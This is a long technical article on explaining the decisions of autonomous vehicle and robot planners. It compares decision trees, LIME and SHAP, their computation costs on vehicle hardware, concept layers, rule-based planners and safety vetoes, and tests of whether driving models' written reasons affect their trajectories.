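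Gjærum and colleagues reduced the dependence on the tree's accuracy in their work on counterfactual explanations, which state how a different input would have changed the output. They search the tree's leaves for a similar state in which the output would be clearly different, preferring states that differ in only a few inputs. They then run the network on this state and report its output. The result might be "if the ship had been 10 metres further out, the front thruster would have pushed harder". The tree may miss a closer example, but the statement is true of the network. A SHAP value can't guarantee an answer to this kind of question.

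### One instant in a long manoeuvre

An attribution explains one output at one moment. But a robot's situation depends on what it did earlier, and it may have chosen its current action for its later effects. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that stops unexpectedly, causing a worker to collide with it. SHAP might attribute the stop to a nearby obstacle, but it would not show that a choice made ten seconds earlier had led the robot into the aisle, or which alternatives the robot had rejected.

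Developers can calculate attributions at every time step, as in the docking study. For one output in one run, the ship's position relative to the berth seemed to matter most for the first 250 steps. The attributions then changed rapidly until about step 750, when the ship arrived. The series shows when the policy starts to respond to different inputs. It can't show that a thruster command at step 200 caused the correction at step 300, because each attribution doesn't account for how the ship reached its current state.

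Saulières classifies explanation methods for reinforcement learning by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or one action. SHAP mainly explains single actions, though some researchers also use it to pick out critical states that help summarize a policy.

Temel addresses the problem with TRACE, a design that records the sensor evidence, the chosen action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice in every decision cycle. In one simulated case, the robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the log shows that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. TRACE can record this because its planning layer compares named actions, whereas an end-to-end network makes no such comparison that a log could capture.

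Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions could be reconstructed with TRACE, compared with none for LIME or SHAP. This is weak evidence for TRACE's advantage. A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains an action, alternatives and a reason, even if the reason is false. The simulation's preset failure rates, such as 2% for cut-off reasons, also largely determine the score. Temel estimated the scores for LIME and SHAP from what they are designed to do, without running them. The underlying argument is still sound, because storing attributions does not record alternatives that nobody calculated.

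Beechey and colleagues' Shapley framework for reinforcement learning separately explains a system's actions, its performance, and the future reward it predicts (called value). Each type of explanation uses a different version of v(A), the quantity in the earlier Shapley formula that is calculated when only the features in A are known.

Suppose a car brakes if, and only if, a pedestrian is in its path, whether or not the road is wet. The penalty for braking for a pedestrian is 1 point on a dry road and 5 on a wet one. The penalty for failing to brake for a pedestrian is 100 points, and there is no penalty when there is no pedestrian. In the background data, pedestrians and wet roads each occur half the time, independently. The car now meets a pedestrian on a wet road.

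| What is explained | Pedestrian | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Action: the probability of braking | +0.5 | 0 |
| Value: the predicted reward | −2 | −1.5 |
| Performance: the reward earned when the policy can use this information | +47.5 | 0 |

The pedestrian lowers the predicted reward by 2 points, but knowing about the pedestrian raises the expected reward by 47.5 points, because without that information the car would fail to brake half the time. The wet road makes the situation worse but doesn't change what the car does. Someone who used SHAP on the predicted reward to explain the braking would wrongly conclude that the car had responded to the wet road.

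Explaining performance also accounts for later effects, since the reward includes what happens after the action. A feature can change the action without affecting performance, for example if it determines whether a robot passes an obstacle on the left or the right and both routes are equally good. However, all these explanations still divide credit among the features of the current state, without identifying an earlier action or describing a plan. To calculate performance, developers also have to find out how the policy performs without some of its inputs. Testing this on a real road would be dangerous, so they need a simulator or a good model of the task.

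### Debugging tool or ranking of features?

Researchers who build these systems disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In the first docking study, Gjærum and colleagues write that relative contributions aren't a complete explanation but can be part of the technical evidence that a ship is safe. Omeiza and colleagues consider their sentences better than feature scores because the sentences name specific causes, but the team relies on SHAP to choose among those causes.

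The case that explanations help with debugging rests on examples. LIME exposed the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting". In one scene from the driving commentary, the car changed lane to the left and planned to move right afterwards. The program's "what if" explanation linked a move to the right to a vehicle braking in the car's lane, but the car had to move right because its lane ran into roadside buildings. Comparing the incomplete explanation with the scene showed that the forest's inputs did not include static objects of this kind.

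The docking trees differed most clearly from the network in runs where the network failed, and Gjærum and colleagues propose using such differences to alert a human supervisor. This needs no attribution, but it would also cause false alarms wherever the tree is simply a poor copy of the network.

These tools are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies related to systems that explain their own behaviour. They found few practical implementations and no accepted standard for evaluating the explanations. A developer who uses SHAP on a robot can still check a particular claim. If the coloured lidar points suggest that the robot turned because of a table leg, the developer can move the table in the simulator and see whether the robot still turns.

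## How much computation does each need, and does it fit a control loop?

Most of a tree's computation happens before the vehicle drives, and reporting the path behind a decision takes a fraction of a millisecond. LIME and KernelSHAP need little preparation, but they may run the planner thousands of times for each explanation. With a neural planner, that usually takes far longer than the time between two decisions. Developers can make this much faster, but most ways of doing so reduce accuracy or detail.

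### Building a tree and reading it

Greedy tree learning takes little computation. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained a tree up to 20 tests deep on five million network traffic records with 39 features each in 13.7 seconds on a PC.

Finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. GOSDT's lower bounds make many cases manageable, but not the worst ones. Still, the developer only has to run this search once.

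Distillation also requires a trained network. For the language-based planner in *GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026), one training run on public driving recordings took about 28 hours of graphics-processor time for perception and 12 hours on a faster processor for planning. The network must then label the examples used to train the tree. At 10 milliseconds each, labelling 100,000 examples takes about 17 minutes. A method like VIPER labels new examples in every round. LIME and SHAP also need the trained network, but not this labelling step or the tree.

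Once a decision tree is built, the number of comparisons per decision is at most the tree's depth. One prediction took 0.05 milliseconds in Tolay's tests. The path followed to reach a prediction is also its explanation. Developers can remove redundant conditions from every path in advance, so the vehicle only has to look up the shortened explanation.

Answering other questions about a tree also takes little computation. The earlier robustness check, for example, goes through the leaves once to find the smallest change that would reverse a decision. An exact answer for a neural network can take far longer.

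### Exact Shapley values for a network

With 50 inputs there are 2⁵⁰ coalitions, or about 10¹⁵. At 10 milliseconds per pass through the network, evaluating each coalition once would take about 357,000 years. Even with the 25 inputs of the highway simulator described earlier, it would take nearly four days.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, if the features are independent, SHAP values can be calculated efficiently exactly when the model's average output can. The SHAP values add up to the output minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the average. In the other direction, the proof calculates the average under several altered sets of feature probabilities and recovers the SHAP values from the results.

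The earlier braking policy shows how this can work. The car brakes for a pedestrian (P), or if the gap is short (G) and closing fast (S). In the case to explain, a pedestrian is in the path and the gap is short but steady. In the background, each condition holds half the time. Suppose G and S are each known with probability p. If P is known, the car certainly brakes. If P is unknown, the average output is 0.625 − 0.125p². Knowing P therefore adds

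0.375 + 0.125p²

The average of p² between 0 and 1 is one third, so the average of the whole expression is 0.417. That is the same Shapley value for P as before, calculated without listing the coalitions.

The average output of a tree is easy to calculate by multiplying each leaf's value by the probability of reaching it and adding the results. SHAP with independent features is therefore tractable for trees, and it is also tractable for linear regression. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the same calculation is #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, and for neural networks built from such units. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as a class of counting problems generally thought to be harder than NP. A model that is easy to read, such as logistic regression, can therefore still be hard to explain exactly with SHAP.

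Correlated features make conditional SHAP much harder to compute. It is intractable even for very simple classifiers if all the features depend on one common cause. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a decision tree and a recorded data set, conditional SHAP is NP-hard, while interventional SHAP takes polynomial time.

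They found a similar divide among tree ensembles. If the ensemble adds or averages its trees' outputs, interventional SHAP remains tractable, because a program can explain each tree separately and add the attributions. If the ensemble takes a majority vote, this method no longer works and the problem is NP-hard. For the neural networks they studied, the problem is hard even when a single reference input supplies all the unknown values.

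*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines what makes SHAP values hard to compute for binarized neural networks, whose weights and unit outputs can only be −1 or +1. The calculation takes polynomial time if the width of the layers has a fixed limit, but limiting only the number of layers doesn't make it tractable. The paper also proves that for decision trees, with enough processors working in parallel, the time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

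All the hardness results concern exact values in the worst case. They don't rule out good approximations or fast calculations for particular networks.

### TreeSHAP's shortcut

TreeSHAP does not have to list coalitions because whether a case reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the leaf's path. In the path-dependent mode, each of those features contributes one factor to the leaf's weight. A known feature contributes 1 if the case passes the tests on that feature and 0 otherwise. An unknown feature contributes the share of training examples that took the same branches at those tests.

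The Shapley formula gives all coalitions of the same size the same weight, so the algorithm needs only one running total for each size. A path with ten features requires 11 totals instead of 1,024 separate coalitions. For T trees with at most L leaves and a maximum depth of D, one explanation takes time proportional to

T × L × D²

For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, this is 230,400. The actual number of operations is some multiple of that, but it doesn't double with every added input.

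Newer versions of TreeSHAP reduce the effect of depth. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes Linear TreeSHAP, which encodes the running totals in a polynomial and takes time proportional to L × D for each tree. For example, if two features have factors a and b, the product (1 + ay)(1 + by) equals 1 + (a + b)y + aby². The coefficient of y sums the coalitions of size one, and the coefficient of y² covers size two.

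Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) report in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that Linear TreeSHAP can suffer from rounding errors. Their method averages over p, as in the braking example. They found that eight values of p are enough to reach the limit of the computer's precision, even for very deep trees. On 12 benchmark models, the method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. The developers of XGBoost, a widely used program for tree ensembles, have adopted it.

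Interventional TreeSHAP takes more computation because the standard software repeats the calculation for every background case. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) processes the background data once, before any explanations. The work this preparation requires grows roughly as 2ᴰ, where D is the tree depth, compared with 3ᴰ for the method's predecessor. On one large data set with trees of depth 12, the whole job took under two minutes instead of 58. The method could handle depths of up to 21 on a computer with 50 GB of memory.

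### Measured times and stability

Tolay timed TreeSHAP on three models that detect attacks in network traffic.

| Model | One prediction | One explanation | Each explanation in a batch of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.05 ms | 1.3 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Random forest, 150 trees | 14 ms | 126 ms | 140 ms |
| XGBoost, 300 trees | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms | 0.29 ms |

XGBoost had twice as many trees as the forest, but its trees were at most eight tests deep instead of 20. If these models were planners that decided every 100 milliseconds, TreeSHAP could explain each decision in time for the single tree and XGBoost, but not for the forest. For the single tree, TreeSHAP took about 25 times as long as the prediction, which already supplies the decision path.

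Much larger ensembles can be slow to explain even with algorithms made for trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports tests on text classifiers with 24,000 to 181,000 leaves. TreeSHAP took 27 milliseconds to 1.7 seconds per explanation, and Linear TreeSHAP took 7 to 87 milliseconds. The paper's new method, QuadraSHAP, was two to four times as fast as Linear TreeSHAP.

Tolay also changed the inputs slightly, without changing the predicted class, and compared the five features with the largest attributions before and after. The average overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list, was 0.89 for the forest, 0.87 for the single tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. In a typical XGBoost comparison, one of the top five features changed. XGBoost took the least computation to explain in large batches, but its explanations were the least stable.

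The work targets small devices with limited computing power, but all the measurements come from a PC with a ten-core processor and 32 GB of memory. Tolay warns against treating these results as evidence for constrained devices, so they can't show whether a drone's computer would be fast enough.

### A time budget for a neural planner

A neural planner with 50 named inputs might take 10 milliseconds per pass and make a decision every 100 milliseconds. The decision itself needs one pass, which leaves time for nine more, but changing each input once, one at a time, would take 50.

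If LIME uses 5,000 altered inputs, one explanation takes 50 seconds. If KernelSHAP uses 2,148 coalitions and fills in the unknown features of each from 100 background cases, it needs 214,800 passes, which take about 36 minutes. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover almost 700 metres before the LIME explanation was ready and about 30 kilometres before the KernelSHAP one.

Batching, which sends many inputs through the model together, can save most of this time without changing the result. Tolay's forest took 14 milliseconds for one prediction and 25 milliseconds for 5,000. A large neural network would gain less if a single input already used most of its processor's capacity. The table assumes that batching reduces the average time to 0.1 milliseconds per input.

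| Calculation | Passes | One at a time | Batched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 50 s | 0.5 s |
| LIME, 500 samples | 500 | 5 s | 0.05 s |
| KernelSHAP, 100 background cases | 214,800 | 36 min | 21 s |
| KernelSHAP, 10 background cases | 21,480 | 3.6 min | 2.1 s |
| Exact SHAP for five groups, one reference input | 32 | 0.32 s | 0.003 s |
| Testing the effect of one input | 5 | 0.05 s | 0.0005 s |

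Using fewer samples makes the result less accurate. Random error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing LIME's samples from 5,000 to 500 roughly triples the error.

A smaller background has the same drawback. In the braking example, the average output was 0.625, which left 0.375 for the attributions to explain. The typical error in that average is about 0.05 with 100 randomly chosen background cases, but 0.15 with ten, or 40% of the amount to be explained.

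Grouping the inputs reduces the computation SHAP needs but loses detail. If 50 inputs describe five vehicles with ten numbers each, SHAP can treat each vehicle as one feature. That leaves only 32 coalitions, so the calculation can be exact for the chosen reference, such as an empty road. The result shows how much each vehicle contributed, but not whether its speed or its position mattered.

Testing whether a small change in one input noticeably affects the output can take even less computation. Under the assumptions of Bilodeau and colleagues, five queries are enough. These take 50 milliseconds, which fits within the planner's time limit even without batching, but someone has to choose the input first.

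Developers can also train a second network to predict the attributions, as in FastSHAP. Each explanation then needs only one pass through that network, but the predictions may be wrong in situations unlike its training data. Another option is to train a tree ensemble to imitate the planner and explain the ensemble with TreeSHAP. Each explanation can then take only a few milliseconds, but the attributions describe the ensemble rather than the planner itself.

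### Planners on vehicle hardware

Real planners can be much slower than 10 milliseconds. Two papers measured planners on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for robots and vehicles. The driving network in *DRIFT* (2026) takes 35 milliseconds per plan when it does not generate language. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) presents a way to speed up larger driving models and tests it on two, SimWAM and DriveWAM. The table shows how long the same numbers of passes would take without batching.

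| Planner | One plan | 5,000 passes | 214,800 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 ms | 50 s | 36 min |
| DRIFT, without language | 35 ms | 2.9 min | 2.1 hours |
| SimWAM, sped up | 0.87 s | 1.2 hours | 2.2 days |
| SimWAM, original | 1.7 s | 2.4 hours | 4.3 days |
| DriveWAM, original | 5.1 s | 7.1 hours | 12.7 days |

These planners use camera images, so LIME or SHAP would hide parts of the image instead of changing 50 named inputs, and might need a different number of passes. But even 100 passes through the sped-up SimWAM would take almost a minute and a half.

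*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of several planners on a full-size electric van. The smallest needed about 60 milliseconds of computation per plan and produced a new plan every 90 milliseconds, which leaves too little time to run the planner even once more. The van's controller adjusted its commands every 10 milliseconds.

An explanation program could also slow down a planner that doesn't wait for it if both run on the same computer. Other software caused such a delay in the van. The median time for a planner called ReCogDrive rose from 627 to 1,334 milliseconds, above the researchers' 1.2-second limit, when the van's standard software was running. It fell to 741 milliseconds after they closed three display programs and the software that relayed the added camera's images.

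Developers therefore need to time explanations on the vehicle itself. Even with no other software running, three of five planners were at least 15% slower on the van than in the laboratory, and one of them was 39% slower, although both computers had the same type of graphics processor.

### During the drive or after an incident

A safety driver needs an explanation within a second or two, though a passenger can wait a little longer. A decision tree's path is available fast enough for the driver, as are TreeSHAP values for a moderately sized ensemble. LIME might also be fast enough with batching if the planner is small.

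Some planners generate sentences while driving, which takes far less computation than thousands of extra passes. GridDriver's explanations average nine tokens (words or parts of words). On the research vehicle that Winter and colleagues used, the system produced 9.4 plans per second and generated the sentences between plans. *DRIFT* reports that generating language at every step increases the time per plan from 35 to 172 milliseconds. These figures don't measure whether the sentences faithfully describe how the planner made its decisions.

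If there isn't time to explain every decision, the vehicle needs a rule for choosing which ones to explain. Tolay tested several such rules for attack detection. Explaining only the predicted attacks halved the computation on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, but left every missed attack unexplained. In a car, explaining only the decisions to brake would likewise leave out every failure to brake. In Tolay's tests, explaining only uncertain predictions saved over 99.5% of the computation but left out almost all the attacks. A threshold chosen to include about 95% of missed attacks saved only 15% to 23%.

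Explaining decisions afterwards avoids this problem if the vehicle records the planner's inputs. Fifty inputs, stored as four-byte numbers ten times a second, take up about 7 MB per hour, though camera images need far more space. An accident investigator can choose which decisions to explain and wait 36 minutes for each. KernelSHAP would take about 30 hours to explain all 50 decisions from the five seconds before a crash if it ran one pass at a time, or 18 minutes with the batching assumed above.

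The investigator also needs the exact version of the planner and any random numbers it used. When Huang and colleagues repeatedly gave the DriveVA planner the same camera frame, its planned path varied by about 0.2 metres. Without the original random numbers, the investigator might explain a slightly different plan from the one the vehicle followed.

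## What works when the planner is a large neural network?

A large driving network is easiest to explain when developers make part of the system readable. They can insert named concepts into the network, or use written rules to choose between trajectories and reject dangerous ones. They can also train the network to produce written explanations, but in recent tests those explanations had little influence on where the car went.

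### Why neither approach transfers directly

A decision tree that tests single pixels would be huge and meaningless to a reader. A pedestrian standing one metre further left appears in different pixels, so the tree would need separate branches for each position, size and colour of clothing. Lidar has the same problem, because a single distance reading could come from a person, a bin or a wall. Neural networks handle this by combining many neighbouring readings over many layers. But the intermediate results have no names, so a tree built on them would also be unreadable.

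On images, LIME and SHAP can show which region affected the network's output but not which features in that region it used, a weakness Rudin criticised in heat maps. If a highlighted region contains a cyclist, the network may have responded to the bicycle, its shadow or the general shape of an obstacle. An engineer needs to know which, because relying on each would make the car fail in different situations.

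Bellone, Sell and Soe, in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, consider a fully readable driving system impractical. They suggest using readable rules for high-level decisions, such as changing lanes, and opaque networks for perception. This works if the perception networks output named objects, which a network trained end to end may not do.

### Named concepts inside the planner

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, introduced a way to add the missing names, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). The team came from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. A planner with CW-Net works as follows:

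1. The planner's early layers turn the sensor data into an internal summary of the scene.
2. A concept classifier converts this summary into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. The final stage uses these concepts to score possible trajectories.
4. A display shows the active concepts while the car drives.

According to MIT News, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts. They designed CW-Net to reproduce the original planner's decisions, and driving scores changed by less than 1%.

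CW-Net's explanations apply to the planner with the concept layer in place. If the original network did the driving and CW-Net only ran beside it, the concepts would describe a surrogate, with the same weakness as any other surrogate.

The researchers tried CW-Net on a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver, in three situations on a closed course. For the one involving parked cars, they used a version in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner and had no effect on the trajectory. That test can show whether concept labels are useful to a driver, but not whether they caused the car's behaviour.

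In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although the road was empty. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) attributes this phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

The last test involved a cyclist. The car stopped every time, so the safety driver believed the planner was responding to the cyclist. The concept display suggested it was not, and the driver became more cautious. A later analysis confirmed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency braking procedure had stopped the car.

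Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people. Participants who saw CW-Net's explanations rated their agreement with a wrong belief about the car at 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 for those who did not. MIT News reports that in online studies based on real driving situations from Las Vegas, the explanations also improved people's predictions of what the car would do. The improved predictions are the stronger evidence, because people might give up a belief after reading any explanation that contradicts it, even a false one.

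### Can a concept be faithful if its label is often wrong?

The preprint reports a precision of 23% and a recall of 77% for the concepts. If a concept applied in 100 moments, CW-Net would show it in 77 of them and in about 258 moments when it did not apply, so most of the labels on the display would describe the road incorrectly.

The low precision may partly reflect how rare some concepts are. If a concept applied in only 1% of moments, a classifier that raised a false alarm in 2.6% of the other moments would have the same precision and recall. A safety driver would still see mostly false alarms.

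A label can misdescribe the road and still correctly explain what the planner did. In the phantom vehicle case, "Approaching stopped vehicle" was false, but it explained why the car stopped, and a more accurate description of the road would have hidden the fault. Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful in this sense, because the final stage acts only on the concepts.

But the final stage uses a numerical score, and the score's name may not match what it measures. Suppose the score for "stopped vehicle" also rises for cones, roadworks and heavy rain. The final stage might then learn to use it as a general signal to slow down. The score would still cause the braking, but a driver who read "stopped vehicle" would wrongly expect the car to ignore a cone.

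Engineers can check this in two steps. First, they can change only the concept's score and see whether the trajectory changes as the concept's name suggests. Then they can change the road scene, for example by adding and removing a stopped vehicle, and see whether the score changes to match. CW-Net should do well on the first check because its decisions pass through the concepts, but its precision suggests that it would often fail the second.

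The cyclist test shows why both checks matter. In the preprint's evaluation, the bicycle concept had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.00, so the classifier almost never identified a bicycle correctly. The missing label was therefore weak evidence about what the planner's early layers had registered. The final stage could not have used a bicycle concept that never became active, but it might still have responded to the cyclist through another concept, such as "stopped vehicle". The later analysis of the braking settled whether it had.

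### Planning with written rules

Developers can also replace the learned planner with rules. The best-known recent example is PDM-Closed, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built on a formula from 2000 called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The formula sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and its distance s to the vehicle ahead:

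acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the target speed and s* a safety margin, while δ controls how sharply the car eases off as it approaches its target speed. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared, v₀ is 15 metres per second, δ is 4 and s* is 15 metres. At 10 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, the car accelerates at 0.24 metres per second squared. If the gap shrinks to 12 metres, the acceleration is −0.76, so the car brakes.

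One formula with one target speed drives too aggressively in some situations and too timidly in others. PDM-Closed therefore compares several options:

1. It finds a route through the lanes on a detailed map and follows the centre line.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It creates 15 possible trajectories with the IDM formula, using five target speeds and three positions relative to the centre line.
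4. It simulates each of them for four seconds and scores it for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.
5. It chooses the trajectory with the highest score, but brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

Nobody could work through a decision by hand in reasonable time, since each one involves 600 simulated positions. But an engineer can log the 15 scores and see exactly why the car preferred one trajectory, for example because the faster option came too close to the van. A rulebook with ranked traffic rules can explain decisions in the same way.

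In 2023, a planner built around PDM-Closed placed first among 25 teams in a competition on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planner also had a learned part, but this changed only the planned positions more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller did not use. The learned part improved the score for predicting the human driver's route but did not change the driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's account of the competition, also describes the best planner in simulated driving as mostly rule-based.

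On a set of 1,118 scenarios called Val14, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 when the other vehicles could react. The plain IDM formula scored 77, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72.

The test favoured the rules in two ways. PDM-Closed received the true positions of all objects, which no real car has, and its scoring function closely resembled the benchmark's own. The benchmark is also an imperfect measure of driving, since replaying the human driver's recorded route scored only 80 in the same test.

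### Rules against learned planners in 2026

Learned planners have since caught up with rule-based ones on ordinary scenarios. GIGAFLOW, which learned to drive by practising against copies of itself, scores slightly higher than PDM-Closed on Val14. Rule-based planners have improved too, mainly on difficult scenarios.

In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) noticed that many of PDM-Closed's failures had simple causes. It could not change lanes, and it chose its route only once, at the start. Their rule-based planner, RAD, updates its route at every step and considers neighbouring lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic. If something blocks the road, RAD reduces the penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving against traffic. An explanation of a RAD decision therefore has to include whether these penalties were reduced.

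*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested 16 textbook planners, each pairing one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of choosing the speed and exact trajectory. The best planner on nuPlan follows the map route and picks the safe curve with the lowest penalty from a fixed family. It came within three points of PDM-Closed on Val14 without copying the benchmark's scoring function.

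The table includes these planners, some learned ones and several combinations. Test14-hard contains scenarios chosen because PDM-Closed performed poorly on them, which puts that planner at a disadvantage. InterPlan adds obstacles such as crashed cars and people who cross unexpectedly. In all three tests, other vehicles could react.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
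| IDM | rules | 77 | 62 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 75 | 42 |
| Look's best on nuPlan | rules | 90 | 79 | – |
| RAD | rules | – | 81 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 82 | 69 | 25 |
| LAD | learned | – | 71 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | 94 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | combined | 93 | 82 | – |
| RAD-LAD | combined | – | – | 74 |
| Mosaic | combined | 94 | – | 54 |

On InterPlan, RAD scored 72 alone and 74 combined with LAD, a learned planner by the same team, so the rules apparently account for most of the combined score. Rules also hold up better in roadworks. In *Dash2Sim* (2026), which reconstructs work zones from dashcam videos, PDM-Closed beat all the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points when other vehicles did not react. It drove very cautiously, and a combined planner did better still. The learned planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan scenarios, so training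 on roadworks might narrow the gap.

### Rules that depend on a network's perception

A rule-based planner in a real car has to work with imperfect perception. *Look* tested this in a simulator that generates realistic camera images, using UniAD, a driving network that still produces readable intermediate results, including tracked vehicles, predictions of their movement and a map of the drivable area. It kept UniAD's perception and replaced only the learned planner with a rule-based one.

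Nine of the 16 textbook planners drove better than UniAD's own planner. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8, although one newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. The rules brought no improvement against cars that steered directly at the vehicle, because UniAD did not predict the turn.

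Replacing the planner can also help explain a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause could be bad information or bad planning by both. A heat map of the camera image could not separate these causes as directly.

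This test is possible only because UniAD's intermediate results have known meanings. An engineer could not connect a textbook planner to a module that outputs unlabelled numbers.

### Letting rules choose and veto

The emergency braking in the cyclist test is an example of a readable safety layer. The network outputs a trajectory, and a simple rule such as "if the car would hit something within two seconds, brake" can override it. People can read the rule and test it without understanding the network.

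*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a layer contributes. The system, also called Mosaic, combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a learned planner that already includes some rule-based processing. Each planner proposes a trajectory at every step. Mosaic rejects any proposal that would cause a collision within two seconds, scores the rest and follows the highest-scoring one. If it rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop.

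The score first penalises collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and standing still. If neither proposal has a problem of this kind, the comparison depends on

(2 × comfort + 5 × progress + 7 × time to collision) / 14

with each quantity between 0 and 1. Suppose both proposals are fully comfortable. One scores 0.6 for progress and 1 for time to collision, which gives 0.86. The other scores 1 for progress but only 0.5 for time to collision, which gives 0.75. Mosaic chooses the first, and its log shows that the second came too close to another vehicle.

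With their original safety checks, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* each caused 25 collisions on Val14. Mosaic, which combines the two planners, caused 16 with its stricter veto and 40 without it. When each planner ran alone with Mosaic's veto, PDM-Closed caused 17 collisions and FlowDrive* caused 15. The safety gain therefore comes from the veto rather than from combining the planners. Combining them improved the overall driving score and worked best in unusual situations. In ten scenarios with crashed cars on the road, both planners scored 0 on their own and Mosaic scored 29.8.

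Mosaic records which of its two planners won and why, but not why the learned planner, FlowDrive*, proposed its trajectory. This gap is substantial because FlowDrive* supplied the executed trajectory in about 71% of steps. It won 18.6% outright, and its trajectory was also used in the 52.6% that ended in a tie.

A safety layer also has physical limits. If a car detects a stationary obstacle two seconds ahead and brakes immediately with deceleration d, it can stop in time only if its speed is at most 4d. Mosaic's emergency stop brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is enough up to about 115 km/h. The two planners' original braking, at 4.05, would be enough only up to about 58 km/h. Any delay or a wet road lowers these limits.

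The veto also depends on perception and prediction. Mosaic predicts that other vehicles will keep their current speed and direction, so it can miss a car that suddenly turns. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the 16 remaining collisions to this simple prediction and to noise in the perception data. They consider ten others unavoidable because of faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin in a collision.

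Finally, a reliable safety layer can hide a bad planner. In the cyclist test, an observer saw the car stop correctly every time and could have wrongly credited the planner. Developers can prevent this mistake by recording whether the planner or the safety layer caused each stop and showing this to the safety driver.

### Driving models that give reasons in words

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a trajectory. Before slowing down, such a model might generate "a pedestrian is entering the crossing, so I will slow down". This is easier to understand than a list of scores. But Bellone and colleagues warn that generated text can be convincing without reflecting how the system works.

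LAD shows how loosely a planner's written explanation can be connected to its trajectory. It can produce a trajectory in 43 milliseconds without any text, or in 102 milliseconds if it first generates up to ten tokens of explanation. Training on written descriptions of traffic and driving decisions raised its score on Test14-hard from 68.9 to 70.8, but this doesn't show that a particular sentence caused a particular trajectory.

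Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the connection between stated reason and action in four models. They let a model generate its reason, changed the text, and had the model produce a trajectory from the altered text and the original images. For example, they replaced "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the path was clear. If the reason determined the action, the new trajectory should no longer include a stop.

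Any change of wording can slightly alter a model's output, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. They calculated

effect of meaning = change after altering the meaning − change after paraphrasing

If the altered reason moved the planned path by 0.5 metres and the paraphrase moved it by 0.4, only the 0.1-metre difference would count as an effect of the change in meaning. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the camera images.

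Changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras, across models and benchmarks. In a second experiment, the researchers erased from the images the object that a model had named in its reason, then ran the model again to see whether both the text and the trajectory changed. They conclude from the two experiments that the stated reasons are only weakly connected to the driving.

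Blanking the cameras is an extreme change, so changing the text might have a smaller effect even if the text does influence the car. A car that ignores a false statement that the path is clear is also safer than one that acts on it. But if the car brakes for the pedestrian whatever the text says, the text isn't causing it to brake, and an investigator should treat the text as a separate output that may be wrong.

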